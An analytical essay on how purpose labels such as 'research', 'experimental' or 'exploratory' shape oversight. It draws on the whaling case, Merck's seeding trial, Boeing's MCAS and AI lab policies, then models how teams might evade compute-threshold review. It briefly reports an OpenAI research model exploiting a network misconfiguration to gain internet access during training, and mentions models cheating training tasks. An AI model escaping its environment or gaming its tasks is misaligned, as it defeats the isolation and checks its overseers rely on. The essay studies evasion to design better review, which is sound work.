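Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham*, argued that "for purposes of" refers to the aims someone is really pursuing. In his view, the Court had effectively accused Japan of bad faith while claiming not to consider its intentions. He argued that Japan deserved a strong presumption of good faith, but that the majority had expected it to prove its case and had counted every gap in its explanation against it. "Doubts are not proof," he wrote, adding that a badly designed study still counts as a study.

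Abraham would have ruled against Japan only if its methods were manifestly unsuited to its aims or its sample was manifestly too large, and he found neither. Walløe had criticized parts of the program but had also calculated that detecting a change in the age at sexual maturity would take around 900 minke whales.

In his dissenting opinion, Judge Yusuf (2014) found it paradoxical to call a program scientific research and then deny that it was for purposes of research. He thought scientists should decide sample sizes, and pointed out that the majority had never said what number would be reasonable. He also found the ruling hard to reconcile with the Scientific Committee's recommendation to use data from both Japanese programs in its own work.

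The judges who addressed whether the whaling program was commercial disagreed. Judge Bennouna concluded in his dissenting opinion (Bennouna, 2014) that the Court needed to decide the question and that the program was not commercial. Judge Bhandari, who had voted with the majority on the permits, called it commercial whaling in his separate opinion (Bhandari, 2014).

The dissenters were right that an honest but careless researcher can fail the majority's test. Abraham's alternative has a different weakness. Only Japan knew why it had chosen its numbers, and an outsider can hardly show that a sample is manifestly excessive when the plan does not explain its size. In an AI laboratory, failing the majority's test would lead to a ten-day review instead of a finding that a country had broken a treaty, so it is more reasonable there to expect the team to explain its choices and to send doubtful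 cases to review.

The ruling did not end Japan's research whaling. *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice*, from the Fisheries Agency of Japan, stresses that the Court had not rejected lethal methods as such, and presents a successor program, NEWREP-A. Under that program, Japan planned to take 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. In 2019 Japan left the convention and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A purpose test can lead people to write a better research plan, and reviewers may struggle to tell whether the purpose has also changed.

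### A drug trial run by a marketing division

A company can also run a study that looks sound but has another purpose. In a seeding trial, a drug company says its study is meant to answer a scientific question, but mainly wants doctors to become familiar with its product and prescribe it.

Merck's ADVANTAGE trial compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older and cheaper drug, naproxen. Its stated aim was to measure how well patients with osteoarthritis tolerated each drug in the stomach and gut, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Merck's ADVANTAGE trial misled patients, claim researchers* (2008). The trial enrolled more than 5,500 patients at about 600 sites. The *Annals of Internal Medicine*, a leading medical journal, published the results in 2003, and Merck withdrew Vioxx the following year because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

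*The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the trial's history from internal Merck correspondence, reports and presentations obtained by plaintiffs in two lawsuits over Vioxx. It concluded that Merck's marketing division designed the trial for marketing objectives and handled the collection, analysis and distribution of the data. Merck did not tell the patients, the participating doctors or the institutional review boards about the division's role. According to NEJM Clinician, Merck also tracked how many prescriptions the participating doctors wrote for Vioxx and a competing drug. Those figures would be useful to a sales team but unnecessary for comparing side effects.

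Merck disputed the conclusion. Jonathan Edelman, a senior scientist at the company, said that the trial's objectives were scientific and that Hill and colleagues had relied on a limited selection of documents and failed to distinguish between Merck's scientific and marketing departments, MM&M reported. Members of Hill's team had also worked as paid consultants for people suing Merck, which gave them access to the records but also a reason to interpret them unfavorably. Still, the objection about selection would be stronger if Merck had released other documents showing that its scientists had planned the trial.

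The whaling test might not have flagged ADVANTAGE, which compared two drugs on a real medical question and led to a published analysis. Its sites averaged only about nine patients each, which suits a company that wants to reach many doctors, but large trials often use many sites for ordinary reasons. NEJM Clinician noted that it can be difficult to tell a seeding trial from a legitimate one without internal records.

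Motive mattered more in Merck's study than in the whaling case because patients had agreed to take part. A person might accept some risk to help answer a medical question but refuse the same risk to help a company sell a drug. A review board that knew about the marketing objectives could have required Merck to tell patients about them.

Researchers later reached a similar conclusion about STEPS, a trial of the epilepsy drug gabapentin. Two of them were paid consultants for plaintiffs in lawsuits over the drug, according to MDedge. Such accounts depend on records that companies rarely release, so they cannot show how common seeding trials are.

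### A new aircraft function described as an old one

The investigation of Boeing's 737 MAX concerned a different kind of label, with the dispute over whether to call a flight-control function new. Regulators had approved the first MAX in March 2017 as the 12th derivative of the existing 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Regulators approving a derivative concentrate on what has changed, so calling something new can lead to more work.

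The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down in some of these conditions. The aircraft already had a function called Speed Trim, which also moved the horizontal tail automatically.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a concern that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might make certification and training more demanding. The proposed solution was to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim and use the name MCAS only internally. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed.

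Boeing had a strong reason to limit training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power to move the tail. In 2016 an FAA office that evaluated pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency did not require simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737.

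In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes partly on the description of MCAS, but also on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*).

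Boeing had said that it briefed the FAA several times about extending MCAS to lower speeds. It also said MCAS was part of the flight controls and needed no separate training, because pilots could respond to a failure with an existing procedure. After the report, the company acknowledged mistakes. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of those pilots of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors did not charge the other.

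MCAS did resemble Speed Trim, so the description was partly accurate. The 2013 minutes are important because they connect the choice of words to the amount of scrutiny. An AI team's message saying "call it exploratory or we'll need the full review" would be similar evidence. Even without such a message, reviewers can compare what the new system can do with what the old one could. After Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds, reviewers would have needed to repeat the comparison with Speed Trim.

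### Where people honestly disagree

The line between research and ordinary work can be unclear even when nobody is hiding anything. A hospital may introduce a checklist and count infections to improve its care. American rules on human subjects require review board approval for this work only if it is also research, which the rules define as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." Research therefore receives more review than ordinary work in hospitals, the reverse of the situation in whaling and at the invented laboratory.

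One project can have both purposes. In a project that began in 2003, more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, introduced simple measures such as handwashing and prompt removal of unneeded catheters. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped run the project and measured the results. Within three months, the typical unit's rate of catheter-related bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero.

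The university's review board had decided the project was exempt from review. In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections disagreed. The hospitals were improving care, but the researchers were also testing whether the program worked and publishing what they learned. After public criticism, the office said in 2008 that hospitals could keep using the checklist without research review because they were now using it only for care.

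The measures at the bedside were the same before and after that decision. The difference was whether anyone was using them to produce knowledge for others. Neither side had an obvious reason to disguise the project, and both had a plausible interpretation of the rule. Publication does not prove that a project is research, because a hospital may publish routine improvement work so that others can copy it.

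AI laboratories will have similar cases. For example, a team may train a model to compare two methods and hope to release the better one if it is good enough. Calling the run exploratory is partly true. If the laboratory wants to review models that could reach the public, it can require review whenever release is one of the planned outcomes, even if it is not the main one. The team would not have to choose a single purpose, and an honest mistake about the category would matter less.

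### Evidence of purpose that reviewers can observe

These cases suggest four checks that do not require reading anyone's mind. None is decisive alone:

| Check | JARPA II | ADVANTAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the output? | Scientists used the data, and consumers bought the meat | Journal readers used the results, and Merck followed doctors' prescriptions |
| What happens on success? | The program had no end date | Participating doctors might prescribe more Vioxx |
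| Does the scale fit the question? | Japan could not adequately justify 850 minke whales a year | About nine patients per site, which is ambiguous |
| Does anyone analyze the results? | Two papers, neither on the stated aims | Yes, in a leading journal |

**Who uses the output.** If a product team copies the checkpoint from an exploratory run, the "exploratory" label no longer fits, whatever the researchers intended. The team may have honestly changed its plans after a surprisingly good result. Reviewers can learn more from arrangements the team made before it knew the result, such as a reserved place on a release schedule or a contract that promises the model to a customer.

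Before a run starts, reviewers can have the team write down what it will do after a good result and after a bad one. If the team would run a larger experiment after a good result and abandon the method after a bad one, the run informs a research decision. If a good result would lead to release, the team is developing a product, even if it will also learn something. A team can lie, but reviewers can later compare its dated statement with what it does.

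One test is whether the scale of an experiment fits its question. Suppose a team says it wants to know whether a new training method still helps at 10²⁴ FLOP. It needs to compare a model trained with the method to one of similar size trained without it, which could come from an earlier run. If it trains only one large model and has no comparison, it cannot answer its question. Some methods behave differently at large scale, so a large run is not suspicious in itself. But as in the whaling case, the team should be able to explain why a run a tenth the size would not do.

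Reviewers can check whether anyone analyzes the results. A research team would normally leave plots, comparisons and a written conclusion, even if the experiment failed. Reviewers should allow time for this, as the Court did, and look for analysis that addresses the stated question. ADVANTAGE passed, so this check is better at exposing a careless false label than a careful one. A team would lose far less time writing a short report than waiting out a ten-day delay.

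Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alarms but misses more mislabeled runs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs labeled exploratory are production work, and a check flags 80 percent of those but also 20 percent of the correctly labeled runs. It flags 80 mislabeled runs and 180 correctly labeled ones, so only 31 percent of the flags are correct. If reviewers act only when a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the run, they act on 64 mislabeled runs and 36 correctly labeled ones. The share of correct flags rises to 64 percent, but the number of mislabeled runs missed rises from 20 to 36.

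The checks are not fully independent, because a team that invents a research question can also write a plausible plan and a brief analysis to match. Evidence from outside the team, such as a product group's release schedule, is a more useful second check because the team would find it harder to arrange.

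## How labels decide the review of AI work

Checking the purpose of AI work is useful only where a rule treats some purposes differently from others. AI laws and company policies distinguish research from deployment (putting a model to use) and experimental releases from general ones. Some duties apply only to "frontier" models, roughly the most capable ones, and some limits apply to capabilities work but not to safety work. Many of these boundaries are vague enough that honest people can disagree about them. None of the cases below shows that a developer chose a label to escape review.

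### Research exemptions in the EU AI Act

One of the two research exemptions in Article 2 of the AI Act covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes it narrower than the whaling convention's exemption. A laboratory that trains a model to compare two methods, but would also sell it if it turned out well, could not rely on this exemption.

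The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. A company does not have to claim a scientific purpose, so ordinary product development qualifies. But the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and according to the Act's preamble, a product of exempt research must comply with the Act once it reaches the market.

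A model reaches the market when a company first supplies it for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free public trial can count, even if the company calls it experimental. Under the preamble, a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes normally stays outside the rules, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that helps engineers find bugs in research code would probably stay outside the rules, but one that ranks job applicants would be covered because it affects the applicants' rights.

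The exemption is harder to apply to the largest runs, because a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be months before release. This deadline applies to a company that intends to market the model, but arguably not to one that intends only to study it, because of the research exclusion in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. On that reading, the company's plans would determine whether regulators learn of the run before it ends.

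California's SB 53 has a similar boundary. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but giving outsiders access for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. A company that opened a model to the public and collected feedback could argue that evaluation was its main purpose. The argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for their own work, but the statute doesn't set a number of users above which access counts as deployment.

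### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with the word "Experimental" in its name, and within days opened it to free users of the Gemini app. It did not publish a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Critics pointed out that Google had promised the US government in 2023 to publish reports on significant new public models, and had made similar commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

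Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. She said such releases let the company put out a model in a limited way and improve it with feedback before the full launch. She added that Google had already tested this model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

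Google published the Gemini 2.5 model card on 16 April, 22 days after the model's first release and two months before general availability in June. Critics called the card thin, and Google added more detail later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including outside testing.

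Nobody showed that Google had skipped the tests, so the dispute was about when it had to publish its findings. The label meant users should expect changes and faults, but it did not limit how many people could use the model. If a card is meant to inform the public about a model's risks, the date the public first gets access matters more than the date the company considers the product finished.

There is little reason to think Google invented the label to delay the card, since it had already called earlier Gemini models experimental. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had no card when Doshi spoke, even though it was generally available, so the label cannot fully explain why Google's documentation was late.

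### GPT-4.1 as a non-frontier model

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, its name for a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the model's improvements made a safety report more important. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 percent on a test of real programming tasks, compared with 33.2 percent for the older GPT-4o, which did have a system card.

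When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said the model performed about as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests and introduced no new ways of interacting with it. He also said it did not surpass o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in April. On this view, a model can be much better than its predecessor and still not be a frontier model if the company already offers a more capable one.

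The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised to publish safety findings "with each frontier model release". The announcement did not define "frontier model". It listed earlier releases for which OpenAI had published such findings, including GPT-4.5, the smaller and cheaper o3-mini, and two products, Operator and deep research. Readers could not tell from that list whether GPT-4.1 would qualify.

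A numerical definition would settle such disputes but could exempt more models. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training computation is right, OpenAI voluntarily published findings about a model that California's definition would not have covered.

A model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be tested. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers of less advanced models from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Developers who use it begin with preliminary tests that need few resources and have separate measures for frontier models. Under a scheme like this, the label would change how much testing a model gets, so a wrong label would matter less than it does when the label can exempt a model from reporting altogether.

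### OpenAI's stages

Companies used to focus their reviews on release. In 2023, OpenAI described a board it ran with Microsoft to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. The first model the board considered was GPT-4. The board did not decide whether either company should train a model of a particular size or capability.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment to include applying a system to certain real-world tasks as well as releasing it to users, so a model that a company uses only internally may already be deployed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed serious incidents involving internal models that had never been available to the public. A review triggered only by public release would have come after those incidents.

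By November 2026 OpenAI had three stages, with a safety review before a model can advance to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them:

| Stage | What happens | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train, test and use models in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use models for practical work | Growing reliance on the model's own behavior and on controls around it |
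| External deployment | People and organizations outside the company get access | The same, with broader access to protect |

The boundary between research and internal deployment depends partly on purpose. A researcher who asks a new model to write code for the next experiment is both doing research and using the model for practical work. Reviewers can check which systems a model can reach more easily than they can judge its purpose. OpenAI believes that frontier models should be trained without live internet access. After internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and other internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If the researcher's model needs one of those connections, reviewers can treat the work as internal deployment without settling whether it is research.

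Some of OpenAI's other rules depend on intention, and some on capability. In August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, partly to test its safeguards. A model trained purely for study would have fallen outside the two-week pause, so OpenAI needed a way to decide which models it intended to deploy. The monitoring rules it announced at the same time cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the company plans to do with it.

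OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires some safeguards before deployment and others during development. If a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier (the High level), OpenAI must reduce the risk before deploying it. If a model could open new routes to such harm (the Critical level), OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A model at the Critical level therefore needs safeguards even if OpenAI calls it experimental.

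In September 2026 OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It presented this as a step toward safety cases, the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies make to show their systems are safe enough. Several senior managers would review each document, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for a run would also cover its safety.

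The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Staff therefore need to know which runs are reinforcement learning and which of those are "frontier". Most runs are easy to classify because the training methods are different. It is harder to classify a run that alternates between imitating written examples and learning from scores, or one in which a small model learns from scores to test a method for a much larger model. OpenAI called the guidelines initial and is working on a framework to turn them into formal rules, which could settle both cases.

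### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic's rules for using a new frontier model depend on the type of research. In an essay of 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models, CNA reports. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Staff may use the model for security and safety research during the 14 days once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

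The exemption makes sense because two weeks without the best available model would also slow the people who look for its faults. But a lot of work improves both safety and capability. For example, engineers might use the new model to find training tasks that an AI can pass by cheating. Removing those tasks is safety work, because it makes the next model less likely to learn to cheat. It may also make that model more capable, because the model has to solve the problems to score well. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend this kind of cleaning as a safety measure, and Anthropic describes improvements to its training environments as part of its alignment work, the effort to make models behave as intended.

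Anthropic could define the exempt work by its main aim, by its expected effect on the next model, or by a list of permitted projects. The cleaning project would probably be exempt under the first definition but might have to wait under the second. A list would be easier to check but would need regular updates.

The other terms in the rule need definitions too. Post-training can continue for weeks after pretraining, so the 14 days could begin at several points. Unless the rule also covered checkpoints, a team could use an unfinished one for capabilities research before the waiting period started. A company that releases several models a year also has to decide which ones advance the frontier.

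Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as capabilities and which as safety. The post notes that Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge this but did not commit anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the model. The objection is fair because the rule's exemption depends on a project's purpose. However, Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment of its models and safety practices by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A longer wait would make the definitions more important, because a project that didn't qualify for the exemption would be delayed by months instead of two weeks.

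Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, while small-scale research and development continued. Some small runs are normally preparation for a large one, so an outsider might call them an early part of the delayed project, while the company calls them separate research. The lineage test is a workable way to decide. Under this test, a small run was part of the delayed project only if the large run starts from its checkpoint.

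A law could make the research label less important by requiring earlier review. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a proposal by Amodei that would require companies to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or use it internally. The need for an assessment would no longer depend on whether a company planned to release the model, but the law would still have to define a frontier model.

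### How much work an exploratory label could cover

An exemption for exploratory work could cover most of what an AI company spends on developing models. For Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models:

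| Company and period | Research computing | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |

The figures are rough. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one family of video models and would fall to about 12 percent without those models.

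The last column also includes more than exploration. Denain and Wu list experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. Synthetic data made for a product is part of production, even if a different run uses it. The percentages also don't measure FLOP. Chips often sit idle during experiments while staff find errors or restart failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run.

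Suppose the invented laboratory spends $100 million a year on computing, 10 percent of it on final runs. The other $90 million could pay for 45 runs like the $2 million one of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 22 if exploratory work gets only half as much computation for each dollar. Most of the money would go to much smaller jobs that no reviewer needs to see, but the budget alone would not stop a team from training a model of reviewable size under the exploratory label.

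### An exploratory run that becomes a product

Suppose a team at the invented laboratory wants to know whether a new training method still helps at large scale. It labels a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP "exploratory" and records in advance that it will propose a larger run if the method works and abandon the method if it does not. The run ends on day 30, and by day 40 the team has written a report comparing the model with an earlier one of the same size.

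The model is much better than anyone expected. On day 50, a product group asks for a copy of the checkpoint, which it plans to fine-tune with 2 × 10²² FLOP and release on day 90.

The checks of purpose used in the whaling and drug cases support the exploratory label up to day 50. Only researchers used the output, and success would have led to another experiment. The team had a comparison that justified the size of the run, and it analyzed the result. The request then changes who will use the output and what happens next. The laboratory should reclassify the model on day 50 and complete the full review before the product group receives the checkpoint.

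Waiting until day 90 would be too late, because by then the product group would have spent weeks on the model, used it for practical work and possibly promised it to customers. If the laboratory counted jobs separately, the fine-tuning job would not prompt a review, because it is only a fiftieth of the cutoff. Adding the compute recorded for its starting checkpoint brings the lineage total to 1.22 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

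Reclassification on day 50 does not mean that the team lied on day 1. Other evidence could move the date:

| What reviewers find | When the full review was due |
|---|---|
| No plan to release the model before the request on day 50 | Day 50, before the transfer |
| A message on day 20 that the team will release the model if it scores well | Day 20, because release had become a planned outcome |
| A place on the release schedule, reserved before the run | Before day 1, because the label was wrong from the start |

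Only the last finding suggests that someone gave a false description, and even then the product group may have reserved the place without telling the researchers. The message on day 20 may show only that people became hopeful halfway through. The team should have reported the change, but its original description could still have been honest.

A product can also use an exploratory model without copying its parameters, for example by having it write training data or grade the product's answers. According to IT之家, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers be able to find every such use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, so that they can remove its influence if necessary. Records of these uses would also show when an exploratory model had begun to shape a product. Here too the laboratory should review the exploratory model before the product team uses its output, since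 faults in the data can pass into the product. If the team only reads the report and applies the method in a new run, the old model can keep its label, but the new run needs its own classification.

A review on day 50 can examine the finished model, but it comes too late to prevent harm during training. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a network configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家. An exploratory label should therefore postpone only checks on the use of the finished model. Isolation and monitoring during the run must depend on what the model can do.

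If exploratory models from one team keep turning into products, reviewers should reconsider how they classify that team's runs. Suppose 5 percent of exploratory models across the laboratory end up in products, but three of one team's ten do. If every model had the same independent chance, a team with ten models would have three or more end up in products about 1 percent of the time. The team may just be good at choosing methods that work, but its next large run is more likely than most to reach customers, so the laboratory has reason to review that run before it starts.

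## How review can be designed so that avoiding it gains little

Under the invented laboratory's rule, a team can save ten days by trimming a run, splitting it or calling it exploratory. Heavier penalties would deter some teams, but the laboratory could also change the rule so that avoiding review saves less time. Counting all the computation in a model's lineage does this for most split runs. The other changes mainly affect trimming and relabeling, and each has a drawback for reviewers or researchers.

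### Review that grows with the run

In the notch model, a review that costs 5 percent of the computing bill gives teams a reason to shrink runs planned up to 40 percent above the cutoff. Suppose the laboratory instead imposes a burden equal to 5 percent of the price of each FLOP above the cutoff. A team then stops enlarging its run where

A/c = 1.05p.

A team that planned a run at r times the cutoff shrinks it to r/1.05 times the cutoff, or to the cutoff itself if r is between 1 and 1.05. Only runs planned at up to 5 percent above the cutoff therefore end up at the cutoff. The run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP shrinks to 1.14 × 10²⁴ and still gets a review.

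The British government made a similar change in December 2014 to stamp duty, a tax on buying a home. Under the old system, the tax was £2,500 on a £250,000 house and £7,500 on a £250,001 house, according to Gowling WLG's *Stamp Duty Land Tax (SDLT)*. The new system applied each rate only to the part of the price within its band, so the next pound above £250,000 added five pence of tax. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, predicted that this would remove the "dead zones" that the old system had caused in house prices (*The impact of the reforms to the taxation of property transactions*).

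Under a gradual rule, a run just above the cutoff gets hardly any review, so reviewers who worry about models of that size have to set the cutoff lower and look at more runs. Some checks also can't be done in small amounts, since reviewers would learn very little from 2 percent of a test for dangerous capabilities. A laboratory could add whole checks in steps as runs get larger, but each step would be a small cutoff of its own. If each of ten steps cost 0.5 percent of the computing bill, teams would shrink runs planned up to 11 percent above any step. More teams might trim their runs than under a single cutoff, but each would trim less and avoid only a tenth of the review.

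OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed requiring a company to show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The levels would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. Splitting a training run would not avoid review, because the finished model would predict text just as well. But outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them with internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer near a limit could therefore make its model more capable without appearing to approach the limit.

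### Shorter waits

If the laboratory cut its ten-day wait to one day, teams with 100-day runs would have reason to trim a run only if it was planned at no more than 16 percent above the cutoff, rather than 62 percent. The shorter wait would have a larger effect on relabeling. At a 5 percent chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter a false label would fall from 200 days to 20, in proportion to the wait.

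A quick review can be careless unless the laboratory hires more reviewers. The laboratory can instead let training start and check it as it runs. Under the controls OpenAI announced in August 2026, automated systems monitor a model's activity and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A team then loses time only when something looks wrong. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation used to run the models it covers. It addresses only what a model does during training, so reviewers still have to decide whether the finished model is safe to release.

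### A cutoff that teams cannot predict

A team can be sure of avoiding review by stopping at 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP only if it knows that the cutoff is 10²⁴. Suppose the laboratory instead publishes a range of 0.5 to 1.5 × 10²⁴ and draws a cutoff uniformly at random from it for each run, after the team has fixed the run's size. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP then has a 70 percent chance of review, and a run of 10²⁴ has a 50 percent chance. If a review costs $100,000, cutting the run from 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁴ FLOP saves $20,000 in review costs on average but loses $31,000 in net value. With a known cutoff, the same cut would save the full $100,000. Under the random cutoff, the team would still gain a little by cutting its run by about 6 percent.

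An experiment on drunk-driving checks in Rajasthan, India, supports the idea that unpredictable enforcement works better. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned police stations either to keep a sobriety checkpoint at the best location or to rotate it among three locations. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers learned where the police were and changed their behavior. According to the trial's registry entry (Banerjee, 2017), the best policy would put half the checks on roads where police expected less drunk driving. An AI team can't change its plans as easily as a driver can change roads, so the effect in a laboratory could be smaller.

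An unpredictable cutoff treats two identical runs differently, and researchers who find a review arbitrary may feel more justified in evading it. It also lets some runs above 10²⁴ FLOP escape review by luck, although the laboratory could prevent that by setting the whole range below 10²⁴. Keeping the range secret would be worse, because honest teams could not plan and anyone who heard the figure from a friend would have an advantage. A legislature could hardly use a secret cutoff, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires.

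### Random checks of small runs

If reviewers look only at large runs, they cannot know how many of the small ones belong in review. A random sample can tell them. If 2 percent of the runs in a large log are misclassified, the chance that 150 random checks include at least one of them is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

As a rule of thumb, the number of checks reviewers need is about three divided by the share of runs that are misclassified, so they would need 1,500 checks if the share were 0.2 percent. They also have to recognize a misclassified run when they check it. If they miss one in five, they need about 186 checks instead of 150 at a 2 percent share.

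Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate how much of the whole log is misclassified. If three of the 150 runs are misclassified, the best estimate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.4 to 6 percent. That interval is too wide to show whether a new rule has reduced evasion by a third, but it would show whether evasion is rare or common.

Random checks are less useful as a deterrent. If the laboratory checks 150 of 10,000 runs, each run has a 1.5 percent chance of being checked, so the penalty would have to exceed 667 days to deter a team from avoiding a ten-day review. The laboratory could check one in five runs above half the cutoff, where a penalty above 50 days would then be enough, and far fewer of the smallest runs. If each check took two hours, 150 checks would take 300 hours, or about two months of one reviewer's time.

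### What a flag can establish

Software can search the log for suspicious patterns, such as a series of runs just below the cutoff. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are evasive, and the software flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the others:

| | Evasive runs | Other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

A flagged run has a 15 percent chance of being evasive, compared with 1 percent for a run picked at random. Flags save reviewers a lot of searching, but 85 percent of the flagged teams have done nothing wrong. False alarms outnumber true ones because ordinary runs are 99 times as common as evasive ones.

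Once a run is flagged, reviewers who wanted to be 90 percent sure it was evasive would need further evidence about 50 times as common among evasive runs as among innocent ones. A message about avoiding sign-off might be strong enough, but another run of the same size would not be, because innocent ablation studies produce so many of them.

A flag should therefore lead to an inquiry. Reviewers should first look up whether the run started from another run's checkpoint, since that is the quickest question to answer. Suppose this look-up clears 90 percent of the innocent runs and wrongly clears 5 percent of the evasive ones. About 50 innocent runs and 86 evasive ones remain, so 63 percent of the runs still under suspicion are evasive. At ten minutes each, the 585 look-ups take less than 100 hours. If the laboratory instead suspended every flagged run for a week, innocent teams would lose a total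 of 495 weeks, a milder version of what happened in the American structuring seizures.

Teams may learn which patterns the software looks for and make their runs look ordinary. Random checks remain useful because teams cannot avoid them this way.

### The merger rule

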